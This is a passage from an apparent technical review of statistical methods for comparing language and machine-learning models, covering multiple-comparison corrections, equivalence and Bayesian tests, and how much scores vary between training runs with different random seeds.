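An analyst could rank the models better by calculating paired differences and resampling whole families of prompts, but this would require each model's six results on every prompt and a label for the prompt's family. Pairing would probably help, because Kelly and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same prompt within a family. More answers per prompt would help less. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of single answers right and has a 97.5% chance of answering the same prompt correctly all four times, so it fails on the same few prompts nearly every time.

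Outsiders cannot do this analysis on the full test because 432 of the prompts are private to keep them out of training data. On the 112 public prompts, a model would need to lead by at least six prompts, or 5.4 points, for the difference to be significant in an exact test with one answer per prompt. Developers could allow paired comparisons by publishing the item-level results without the private prompts.

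### Why weak tests exaggerate

Statistical tests with low power also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect. Card and colleagues describe two models that disagree on 10% of items and have a true gap of 2 points. On a 500-item test set, the standard error of the gap is 1.4 points, so an observed gap is significant only if it is at least about 2.8 points. Every significant result in favour of the better model therefore overstates the true gap by at least 40%. In their simulation, power was about 25%, and the significant gaps were on average 1.9 times the true gap. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to 1.1 times.

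Statisticians call this a type M error, for magnitude. A type S error, for sign, is a significant result that favours the worse model. If the true gap were 0.2 points on the 1,000-item test, only about 5% of test sets would give a significant result, and in more than a quarter of those the worse model would appear better.

These errors come from selection. If a developer reports every comparison, the reported gaps are right on average, however small the test set. If only significant gains reach a paper or a product decision, the reported gains will be too large on average, and a later test on new items will usually show a smaller gain. The 3-point gap between A and B is a fair estimate if the developer would have reported it whatever its size, but the true gap is probably smaller if this was the one significant result from a long series of small experiments.

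### Many comparisons at once

Ranking k models involves k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine models make 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, testing each pair at a threshold of 0.05 would produce 1.8 false positives on average. If the 36 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84%. The chance is lower because the pairs share models, but it would still be more than half.

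The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05/36, or 0.0014. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of each test's chance, so it stays at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold reduces power. On a 1,000-item test with 10% disagreement, the smallest detectable difference rises from 2.8 to about 4 points, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,800 items instead of 870.

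The Holm correction gives the same protection with less loss of power:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by 36, the next by 35, and so on down to 1.
3. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match.
4. Count a comparison as significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

Holm's procedure works because the multiplier only has to cover the comparisons that could still be false positives. When the procedure first reaches a pair of equally good models, the remaining comparisons include every such pair, so the multiplier is large enough. Holm finds every difference that Bonferroni finds, and sometimes more. In a set of 36 comparisons, Bonferroni would raise A and B's exact p-value of 0.0035 to 0.126. Holm would raise it to 0.042 if it were the 25th smallest and the 24 smaller ones were all significant.

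Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied the Holm correction to scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. The scores came from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, which listed nine models with accuracies from 69.4% to 89.9%. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant:

| Neighbouring models | Gap | Adjusted p-value |
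|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 points | 0.065 |

The adjusted values are identical because the procedure's third step raised two of them to match the one before. Without correction, all three gaps would have been significant, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Meta published only overall scores, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test and treats three as an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps.

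Correcting for multiple comparisons also increases the number of resamples a permutation test needs. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501. Multiplying it by 36 to correct for 36 comparisons gives 0.07, so no gap, however large, could be significant at the 0.05 level.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) ranks 39 current models on German public-sector tasks, with a bootstrap interval for each score, and shows even less separation between neighbours. Of the 38 pairs of neighbours in each ranking, 7 had non-overlapping intervals for summarisation, 2 for question answering and 1 for topic extraction. In question answering, the intervals of 15 models overlapped the leader's. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the question-answering and topic-extraction rankings as tiers, which is sensible, although judging by overlap makes the tiers larger than they need to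 be.

### No difference detected and no difference that matters

A non-significant result can mean that two models are about equally good or that the test was too small to tell them apart. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how sensitive AI judges are to the wording of their instructions, reports these cases separately. It treats differences of less than 0.02 in its score as too small to matter. For relevance judgments, 9 of 24 estimates fell below that limit, but 13 of the 24 comparisons could not have detected an effect as small as the one estimated. The paper does not count small estimates from such comparisons as evidence of a small effect.

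Showing that two models are practically equal takes a different test. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) describes equivalence tests, which start from a limit of practical irrelevance, the largest gap with no practical consequence. The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the limit and the other to rule out a gap equally far below zero. If both are significant at 0.05, the models count as equivalent within that limit. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between the negative and positive limits.

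Two models might score 84.0% and 83.9% on the same 1,000 items, with 51 items that only the better one gets right and 50 that only the other does. The 90% interval for the gap runs from about −1.6 to 1.8 points. This is narrow enough to show that the models are within 2 points of each other, but not within 1 point. If two models are equally good and exactly one of them is right on 10% of items, it would take about 8,600 items to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 1 point of each other.

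In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argue for replacing significance tests with a Bayesian comparison. It combines a prior distribution for the gap between two models with the data to produce a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each possible gap is. They define a region of practical equivalence, which for classifiers extends 1 point either side of zero. The areas of the posterior above, inside and below this region are the probabilities that the first model is practically better, that the two are practically equivalent and that the second is practically better. If one of these probabilities exceeds 0.95, they accept the corresponding conclusion, and otherwise they make no decision.

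With a flat prior, the probability that A is better than B by more than 1 point is about 97.8%, and the probability that the gap is within 1 point is 2.2%, so A is practically better. If gaps of up to 2 points count as practically equivalent, the probability that A is practically better drops to 84%, which is too low to decide.

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classification algorithms on 54 datasets, which made 540 comparisons, and analysed each one in both ways:

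| Significance test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The Bayesian method found the algorithms equivalent in 74 cases, 22% of those where the significance test was inconclusive. More than half of the 74 came from a single pair of algorithms, two versions of the same decision tree. The method also reversed more than a quarter of the significant results or left them undecided.

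### Whether to replace p-values

Benavoli and colleagues' main complaint is that a p-value does not give researchers what they want, which is the probability that one model is better. They add that two different classifiers almost never have exactly equal accuracy, so with enough data a test can reject the null hypothesis for any pair, however trivial the gap. In one of their examples, on a hepatitis dataset, the p-value fell from 0.077 to 0.048 when they used 100 results instead of 15, even though almost all the differences were under 1 point. The p-value combines the size of the gap with the amount of data, and the 0.05 threshold has no practical meaning. They point out that the 0.95 rule follows from stated losses, such as counting a wrong decision as 20 times as bad as no decision, and a developer with different losses can change it.

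But the region of practical equivalence is also a matter of judgement. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses the same region and acknowledges that its limits depend on the analyst's experience and that no limits are uniquely correct. A limit of one percentage point is a poor choice near the top of a scale. On *Humanity's First Exam*, a model at 96.8% makes about 45% more errors than one at 97.8%. An analyst can also choose the limits after seeing some of the results, as *JudgeSense* reported doing.

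Card and colleagues defend significance testing because most comparisons in language research already have the form of a test against a baseline. They consider it premature to discard the approach just because researchers often misuse it, and argue that sharing data and code, planning for statistical power and publishing null results would fix many of the problems.

The two approaches are also more closely related than they may appear, because with the prior that Benavoli and colleagues use, the posterior is mathematically identical to the distribution behind the ordinary t-test they criticise. For A and B, the 95% confidence interval of 1.05 to 4.95 points lies entirely above 1 point, which leads to the same conclusion as the Bayesian analysis. Most of the improvement therefore comes from stating in advance how large a gap matters and comparing an interval with it, which either method allows.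 A Bayesian analysis adds more when there is real prior information, such as a record of how small most previous improvements were.

### How often researchers report tests

Dror and colleagues surveyed the 2017 ACL conference and found significance tests in 63 of 180 experimental papers. Of the 110 papers that used several datasets and so needed to correct for multiple comparisons, only three did, all with the Bonferroni method. Papers in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* did somewhat better that year. Of 33 papers, 18 reported a test, and 4 of the 19 that needed a correction made one.

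The most recent large survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), found a lower rate than Dror and colleagues did. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate, because two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately, but it is more striking because any error bar counted as well as any test. The two surveys do not establish a decline, because Dror and colleagues covered experimental papers of every kind, not only those presenting new benchmarks. People who create a benchmark choose its number of items, so they are in the best position to plan for power.

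## Variation between retrained models

The item-level p-value of 0.0035 for the gap between models A and B is strong evidence that model A is better than model B, but much weaker evidence that A's training procedure is better. How much weaker depends on how much scores vary between training runs, which researchers can measure only by retraining.

### One procedure compared with itself

In 2018, Reimers and Gurevych measured how often an item-level test gives a significant difference between models that differ only by luck in training. They used a BiLSTM-CRF network, a design then common for labelling the words in a text. For each of seven labelling tasks, such as finding names in news articles, they trained 100,000 models with the same code, settings and computer but different random numbers. They randomly assigned half of the models to "approach A" and half to an identical second approach,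 so any significant difference between the two approaches was a false positive about the procedure.

They compared the two sides in three ways. They tested single models against each other, using the paired bootstrap with a threshold of 0.05. They used the same test on the best of 50 models from each side, chosen by validation score. Finally, they trained 25 models per side and ran Welch's t-test on the 25 scores from each, without resampling any items. The table gives the share of comparisons that came out significant:

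| Task | Single runs | Best of 50 | 25 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 29.0% | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| German names (GermEval 2014) | 26.8% | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% |

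A researcher who ran the same procedure twice on the ACE events task would have found a "significant improvement" about one time in three. The largest gap between two runs on that task was 9 points of F1. For English names, a gap of about 0.42 points was usually statistically significant, yet 5% of the pairs of runs differed by more than 0.83 points.

The TempEval figures may contain no training effect, because the one-sided bootstrap test that Reimers and Gurevych used has a false positive rate of about 10% if the scores determine which direction it tests. The figures for the other six tasks are well above 10%.

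### Why an item-level test flags identical procedures

Suppose the procedures behind A and B are equally good on average, and each model's expected performance varies across retrainings with a standard deviation of 1 point. The true gap between one model from each procedure then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 points. The test set adds a sampling error of 1.00 point, so the observed gap has a standard deviation of √(1.41² + 1.00²), or 1.73 points.

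The item-level test allows only for the sampling error of 1.00 point, so any gap larger than 1.96 points counts as significant. The gap between identical procedures has a standard deviation of 1.73 points, so it exceeds that threshold in about 26% of comparisons, although the test's nominal false positive rate is 5%.

The test works correctly here. In many of these cases, one trained model is better than the other and would still be better on new items. The mistake is to attribute the difference to the training procedure when it came from the random seed.

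A larger test set makes this mistake more common, because the test detects more of the small real differences between the two sets of weights. With 4,000 items and the same rate of disagreement, the test would report a significant difference between identical training procedures about 51% of the time, and with 10,000 items about 67%.

Training each procedure several times and comparing the averages reduces the part of the error that comes from training. With five runs each, the standard error of the gap falls from 1.73 to √(2/5 + 1.00²), or 1.18 points. More runs cannot bring it below the item error, and more items cannot bring it below the training error:

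| Runs per procedure | Standard error with 1,000 items | Standard error with 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 points | 1.50 points |
| 5 | 1.18 points | 0.81 points |
| 20 | 1.05 points | 0.59 points |

These figures are slightly conservative because they are based on the assumption that extra runs leave the item error unchanged. In practice, extra runs reduce it a little. A or B may get an item right in some runs and wrong in others, which accounts for some of their disagreements, and averaging over runs reduces these differences.

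If scores vary between retraining runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 3-point gap between A and B is only 1.73 standard errors when used to compare their training procedures, and the p-value is about 0.08. If the same gap were between averages of five runs each, the p-value would be about 0.01.

### Why picking the best run does not solve the problem

Researchers often compare only the model from each side that did best on the validation set. In the experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, this lowered the false positive rate on every task, but not by much, even though discarding runs that do badly on the validation set seems to remove bad luck. For English names, the rate fell as the number of runs per side increased, then levelled off at about 40 to 50 runs, and was still 21% with 100.

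A validation score, like a test score, is only an estimate of expected performance. Reimers and Gurevych give the example of two models from one procedure that both score 78% on the validation set, although by chance one scored below its expected performance of 80% and the other above its expected 76%. On the test set they score 81% and 75%. If the best model from a rival procedure scores 79% on the test set, the winner depends on which of the two tied models the researcher happened to submit.

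They also estimated how far apart two models with the same validation score could be on the test set. In 95% of cases the gap was at most about 0.7 points for English names and 3.7 points for ACE events. Both are well above the gaps that were usually significant under the item-level test (0.42 and 1.97 points). They recommend a validation set about as large as the test set, since many researchers keep it small to save training data.

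### Comparing averages over several runs

Comparing two sets of 25 runs gave the correct false positive rate because the comparison used the spread between runs to measure noise. Reimers and Gurevych give two definitions of when one procedure is better than another, and each calls for a different test. Under the first, the better procedure has a higher average score, which Welch's t-test checks. Under the second, a run of the better procedure has more than a 50% chance of beating a run of the other, which a Mann-Whitney or Wilcoxon test checks.

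Comparing procedures by average score and by how often they win can give different results when a procedure sometimes fails. Suppose one procedure scores 86% in nine runs out of ten and 60% in the tenth, while another always scores 85%. The unreliable procedure wins 90% of the time, but its average is only 83.4%. A developer who can check each model before using it may prefer the unreliable procedure, but a developer who retrains automatically for every customer may not.

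A test on run scores needs a minimum number of runs to reach significance. The Wilcoxon test pairs runs from the two procedures, and with five pairs it can never be significant at 0.05, just as the exact McNemar test cannot with five disagreements. Reimers and Gurevych therefore ask for at least six runs per procedure. Runs matched only by their position in a list have no natural pairing. The Mann-Whitney test does not need paired runs and can reach significance with four runs per procedure.

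Averages over more runs also vary less. For ACE events, two single runs of the same procedure differed by less than 4.3 points in 95% of cases. This limit fell to 1.9 points for averages of five runs and 1.0 for averages of 20.

However, a t-test on run scores treats the test items as fixed. If one procedure is consistently better on these 1,000 items, enough runs will make the difference significant, even if the advantage would disappear on another 1,000 items. This affects comparisons between different procedures, but not the experiment above, in which the two procedures were identical and so equally good on any set of items.

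### Resampling seeds and items together

The Multi-Bootstrap accounts for error from both the choice of test examples and the variation between retrained models. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with 25 retrained copies of the language model BERT, which differ in their initial weights and in the order of their training data. Thousands of earlier papers had studied BERT, usually through a single published copy.

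Suppose that a developer has trained the procedures behind A and B five times each. The Multi-Bootstrap works as follows:

1. Run all ten models on the 1,000 items and store the results in a grid, with one row per item and one column per model.
2. Draw 1,000 items with replacement, and use the same drawn items for every model.
3. Draw five of the models from A's procedure with replacement, and separately five of the models from B's procedure.
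4. Score each drawn model on the drawn items, average the scores for each procedure, and subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The standard deviation of the differences estimates the standard error of the gap, and their percentiles give an interval.

Sellam and colleagues calculate the p-value as the share of repetitions in which the supposed improvement is negative. This is the uncentred, one-sided tail probability, so a developer who did not choose the direction in advance should double it.

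Step 3 changes if the models come in pairs. Models are paired when one procedure starts from the models that the other produced, for example by training each copy of BERT a little further. The program then draws five seeds and uses the same five for both procedures, so the effect of a seed that helped both largely cancels out. Using the same seed number for two different architectures does not pair the models, because the number would produce unrelated weights in each.

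Some procedures have several layers of randomness. A researcher might fine-tune (continue training) each copy of BERT on a specific task with five different seeds. The Multi-Bootstrap resamples the copies of BERT and averages over the five fine-tuning runs of each. If only one model from a rival procedure exists, Sellam and colleagues suggest calculating an interval for the retrained procedure and reporting where the rival model's score falls relative to it, without claiming how much the rival procedure's scores would vary.

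They tested the method on gender bias, using the task of deciding which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. They measured how closely each copy's choices correlated with the real gender balance of 60 occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 copies, so a researcher with a single copy could have concluded that BERT was almost unbiased or strongly biased, depending on the copy. Training each copy further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, with a p-value of 0.001 from the paired Multi-Bootstrap.

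The researchers then trained 25 new models on the swapped text from the beginning, and these had a still lower average of 0.19. They compared them with the further-trained copies in three ways:

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds limits the conclusion to these 60 occupations, and resampling only the occupations limits it to these 50 models. Neither supports the general claim that training on swapped text from the beginning reduces bias more.

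The Multi-Bootstrap becomes exact only as both the number of seeds and the number of items grow. With three seeds, the part of the standard error that comes from training is about 18% too small on average, for the same reason that a bootstrap of any small sample is too narrow. Resampling both seeds and items also counts the variation specific to one model on one item more than once, which increases the estimate. With a single seed, every resample contains the same model, so the method becomes an ordinary bootstrap over items.

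### Seed variation in recent language models

The networks in the 2018 experiment are long out of use, and BERT is no longer a leading model. Researchers who retrained newer language models in 2025 and 2026 still found seed variation, but its size depended heavily on the metric and the kind of training.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting small score differences between models trained on different versions of their data before they retrained one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured from single runs, and they withdrew five conclusions. In one check, replacing carefully selected training examples with the same number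 of randomly chosen ones changed the score by half a point.

Their estimate of the standard deviation between runs is 4.4 points. They set this against a margin of ±3.4 points for the choice of test items, but that margin is a 95% range, equivalent to a standard error of about 1.7 points. On a like-for-like basis, the spread between runs was about two and a half times as large. They also calculated how many runs per recipe a comparison would need:

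n = 2 × ((z_α/2 + z_β) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. With σ at 4.4 points and 90% power, detecting their largest effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Neither was feasible for them. If σ were 1 point, as assumed for A and B, detecting a 1-point difference with 80% power would take 16 runs of each, even with unlimited test items.

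Three runs can show that accuracy varies, but they are too few to measure by how much. The 95% interval for Kirouane and Petrocheilos's standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Their low-scoring run also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter, since 41% of its answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. The typical length of the model's reasoning barely changed between runs (132, 148 and 152 words), so some findings from a single run may be reliable even when its accuracy score is not.

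Other fine-tuning studies found similar instability. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances across five seeds equivalent to standard deviations of about 4.3 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 3.6 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions, five times for each setting. In the most extreme case, the model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so a single run would have shown the direction of the effect but not its size.

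More training data sometimes reduces the variation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared the effect of the seed with the effect of compressing a speech model, using 30 measures of how evenly the model serves different groups of speakers. The seed had the larger effect on 23 of the measures with 460 hours of training audio, but on only 6 with 960 hours. However, the seed's effect had grown by a factor of 1.37 between 100 and 460 hours, and going through the data three times also increased it.

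Results for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, are more mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight training runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters. Benchmark accuracies varied greatly between runs, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed, though scores on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag were relatively stable.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, varies much less. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), adding a component that copies earlier text lowered perplexity by 15 to 40 times the standard deviation between seeds, so three runs per design were enough. Retrained models with similar perplexity may still differ in ability, and *Physics of Language Models* warns against relying on perplexity alone.

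Pairing runs by seed can also help. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model learns better if it first trains on artificial bracket sequences. With three seeds, the ordinary model's average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and training on brackets first raised them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a test of grammar, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so whether the method appeared to help depended on the seed.

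*ReScraper* (2026) detected a difference between two collections of web text by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on each. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, each with a standard deviation of about 0.004. The worst run on the better collection beat the best run on the other, and Welch's t-test gave a p-value below 0.001. Because pretraining is expensive, the study compared seeds only for its smallest model.

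*GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki et al., 2026) reports the variation from both test items and retraining for models that learn language from speech recordings alone. On a test of telling real words from invented ones, one model's item-level 95% interval ran from 73.6% to 74.3%. Retraining a smaller version of the model gave accuracies with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The interval therefore covered only a small part of the range in which another training run's accuracy might fall.

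The older design they compared it with was less stable, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across encoders (the part of the model that turns sound into units). An item-level significance test gave a p-value of at most 0.000003 for a 2.8-point gap between single models of the two designs. That gap is close to the older design's standard deviation, so on its own it would be weak evidence about the designs. Higuchi and colleagues had stronger evidence because they also trained eight encoders of each design, which averaged 66.4% and 72.1% on this test.

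They also separated the sources of variation. Retraining the encoder accounted for 67% to 98% of the variance, depending on the test, and retraining the language model on top of it accounted for the rest. A researcher who reused one encoder and retrained only the language model would have missed most of the variation. Eight runs with the same seed still differed slightly, by 0.02 to 0.15 points. One possible reason is that parallel processors add numbers in an unpredictable order, which changes the rounding. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* lists this among the sources of such differences.

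These researchers pretrained models that are small by current standards, so their results do not show how much a leading model would change if its developer retrained it. Higuchi and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which variance did not depend on scale, but its setting was quite different from theirs.

### Variation that comes from other choices

Retrained models can differ for reasons other than the seed. Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variation separately on five tasks covering images, language and immunology. For each source, they trained 200 models with everything else fixed. To vary the data, they resampled the whole dataset, trained on the resample and tested on items it left out, so both the training and test items changed.

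The choice of data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Repeating the hyperparameter search with the same method and a budget of 200 trials caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights. The variances from the individual sources do not add up to the total because the sources interact.

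A simple binomial calculation for the test set accounted for most of the variation from the data. For a model with 66% accuracy on a test of 277 items, the choice of items alone gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. With 91% accuracy on 10,000 items, it is 0.3 points. The ranking of the sources of variation therefore depends on test size. On a very large test, the seed can matter more than the items, as it did for Higuchi and colleagues.

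Bouthillier and colleagues also explain why repeating only the seed gives a poor estimate of a procedure's average performance. Runs that share the same data split and the same tuned settings have something in common, so their errors do not cancel completely. If V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs, the variance of the average of k runs is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV.

The term V/k shrinks as runs are added, but the other term approaches ρV. If ρ is 0.5, the average of 100 runs is about as precise as the average of two independent runs. The researchers got roughly this precision at best when they varied only the initial weights. Varying the data splits instead gave the precision of 2 to 10 independent runs, and varying everything except the hyperparameter search gave the precision of 2 to 100, depending on the task.

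Varying everything except the hyperparameter search takes little more computing than varying the seed alone, since each run needs a seed and a split anyway. Repeating the search as well would be ideal, but 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours of computing, compared with 21 hours when the search was run only once. One drawback of drawing new random splits is that scores on them can differ from performance on new text, as Søgaard and colleagues found.

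To compare two procedures, Bouthillier and colleagues estimate the probability that one beats the other in a single run:

1. Train both procedures k times, each time on a new data split with new random choices, and pair the scores by split.
2. Find the share of the k pairs in which the first procedure wins.
3. Resample the pairs to get a confidence interval for that share.
4. Conclude that the first procedure is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

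The lower-end requirement guards against noise, and the upper-end requirement guards against trivial differences. The 0.75 comes from their experiments, where it separated ordinary fluctuations from differences as large as published improvements. In the example of A and B, where the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.73 points, a winning share of 0.75 corresponds to a true average gap of about 1.2 points. Only the upper end has to exceed 0.75, so an estimate of 0.66 with an interval from 0.52 to 0.78 would count as a meaningful improvement.

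They checked the error rates in simulations based on their five tasks:

| Method | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs with a fixed threshold | below 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of winning, 50 runs each | about 5% | about 30% |

Comparing averages did badly because the threshold was the size of a typical published improvement, regardless of the number of runs. A t-test on the same averages would have adjusted the threshold for the number of runs, so the table is not evidence against comparing averages. Bouthillier and colleagues also state that their method is for people who control the training. A developer who buys access to a finished model can vary only the test data, so an item-level test is appropriate.

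### Whether the seed is a setting to tune

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, objects to the practice of comparing architectures by changing only the seed. The argument has these premises:

1. The seed is a hyperparameter, so researchers should tune it as they would tune the learning rate.
2. A comparison of two architectures aims to compare either the best model that each can produce or the two families of models.
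3. If the aim is to compare the best models, varying the seed alone produces mostly suboptimal models, because nobody has selected the best seed.
4. If the aim is to compare the families, varying the seed alone covers only a "small biased slice" of each, because a family includes every setting of every hyperparameter.

Bethard concludes that a distribution of scores across seeds is unsuitable for evaluating either best models or model families. Bethard recommends tuning the seed with the other hyperparameters and then bootstrapping the test set for best models, and sampling all the hyperparameters for families. The essay allows an exception for the rare case in which only the seed can vary.

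To see how common the practice was, Bethard searched a large archive of language-processing papers in June 2021 for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network", and classified the 85 relevant papers among the first 100 results:

| Use of the seed | Papers | Bethard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the best model | 12 | Safe |
| Combining several models into one | 13 | Safe |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 | Safe |
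| One fixed seed throughout | 24 | Risky |
| Comparing performance across seeds only | 24 | Risky |

The 48 risky papers make up more than half of the sample. Bethard considers this a conservative estimate because papers that never mention a seed probably used only one. The exact share is uncertain because the sample was the first papers the search engine listed, and one person classified them.

The weakest premise is that researchers should tune the seed. Tuning works if a setting that does well on the validation set also does well on new data. Reimers and Gurevych measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the validation and test scores rank the models in the same order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across seeds, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.42 over the seven tasks. The high false positive rates on most of the tasks show that the models did differ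 on the test set, but validation scores poorly predicted which ones were better.

Tuning the seed therefore brought little benefit. If scores are roughly normally distributed, choosing the best of 50 seeds by validation score would raise the test score by about 0.16 points for English names, where the correlation between validation and test scores was 0.23, and by about 0.55 points for the CoNLL German names, where it was 0.42. Choosing the seed this way would not raise the score on the TempEval task.

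A learning rate that works well for one task is a sensible first guess for a similar one, and nearby values usually give similar results, but neither is true of seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* tested the popular belief that 42 is a lucky seed, and found that none of its five seeds was consistently better across tasks. Bethard acknowledges there is no intuitive reason why one seed should work better than another, and suggests trying several at random. This can be a reasonable way to get one good model, but the chosen seed would be of little use to someone who changed the data or the software.

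The premise that there are only two aims is also open to challenge, because it leaves out comparisons of training procedures. A developer may want to know whether one recipe with stated settings produces better models than another. The random seed should vary in such comparisons, and Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap for them. Dietterich's junk-mail filter is a clear example, because nobody can choose the best seed in advance for every user. Bethard's exception could be read to cover this case, since only the seed is left to vary once the other settings are fixed.

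The objection to comparing model families by varying only the seed is much stronger, and experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues support it. Repeating the hyperparameter search alone caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights, and a hundred runs that differed only in their initial weights were about as informative as two independent runs. An architecture can also look worse than another across any number of seeds because its learning rate was poorly chosen.

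The 24 papers that compared performance across seeds therefore may or may not have made a mistake, depending on what they claimed. Their runs can support the claim that one recipe beats another with the listed settings, provided the analysis also allows for the choice of test items. The same runs are not enough to show that one architecture is better than another, because they test each architecture at only one setting.

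## Comparing the best model from each architecture

A company that trains several models and deploys only one cares mainly about that model's performance. The average matters little because the rejected models do no harm. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, give the example of machine translation, where a developer may train a system once and then run it for a long time. The maker of Dietterich's blood-cell instrument is in the same position. The average is the better measure when training takes too many resources to repeat, and for products like Dietterich's junk-mail filter.

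### A sound procedure

Suppose that A is the best model a team found with one architecture and B is the best it found with another. A sound comparison takes five steps:

1. For each architecture, fix the ranges of hyperparameters to search and the number of models to train, n, before seeing any scores. Give both sides the same effort.
2. Train the n models on each side and score them all on the validation set.
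3. Keep the model with the best validation score on each side.
4. Run those two models once on test items that played no part in any earlier decision.
5. Compare them with a paired test, and report the gap with its confidence interval.

The paired test needs no correction for the number of models trained, because the test items played no part in choosing the models. If A and B were each the best of 50, the p-value of 0.0035 for their 3-point gap would be as valid as if the team had trained only two models. This holds only if the team uses the test items once. If A loses, and its developers train ten more versions and run the new winner on the same items, they are using the test set as a second validation set.

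The result supports the claim that model A does better than model B on items of this kind. It does not show that A's architecture is better than B's, because a new search would find a different pair of models. Reimers and Gurevych found that even when the two search procedures are identical, the best of 50 models from each often differ significantly. A team that wants to know what its searches produce on average has to repeat them from the beginning, which Bouthillier and colleagues described as the ideal method, though it takes a lot of compute.

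The paired test compares only the finished models A and B, so it is valid even if the team tuned A for a month and B for an afternoon. But if A leads because of the extra tuning, it is a mistake to credit its architecture.

Effort can be measured by the number of models trained or by computing time, and the best architecture can depend on which is used. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of feeding words to a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative: fixed GloVe word vectors, GloVe plus vectors from a language model called ELMo, and the same combination with ELMo trained further on the task. They tried 50 random settings of each and estimated the best validation score achievable in a given amount of computing time. GloVe was best for under 2 hours, ELMo without further training for between about 6 hours and a day, and ELMo with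 further training for 10 days. An earlier paper had recommended ELMo without further training, which was correct only for the middle range. A developer should therefore measure effort in whichever unit limits the people who will use the result.

### Why "best" needs a number

Bajgar and colleagues point out that the best performance of an architecture is undefined unless we state how many models it was chosen from. If scores follow a normal distribution, they have no upper limit, so there is no best score. Accuracy has an upper limit, but models close to it may be so rare that nobody would ever train one.

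The distribution of the best of n follows from a short argument. Let F(x) be the probability that one trained model scores x or less. The best of n models scores x or less only if all n of them do. If the runs are independent, the probability of this is

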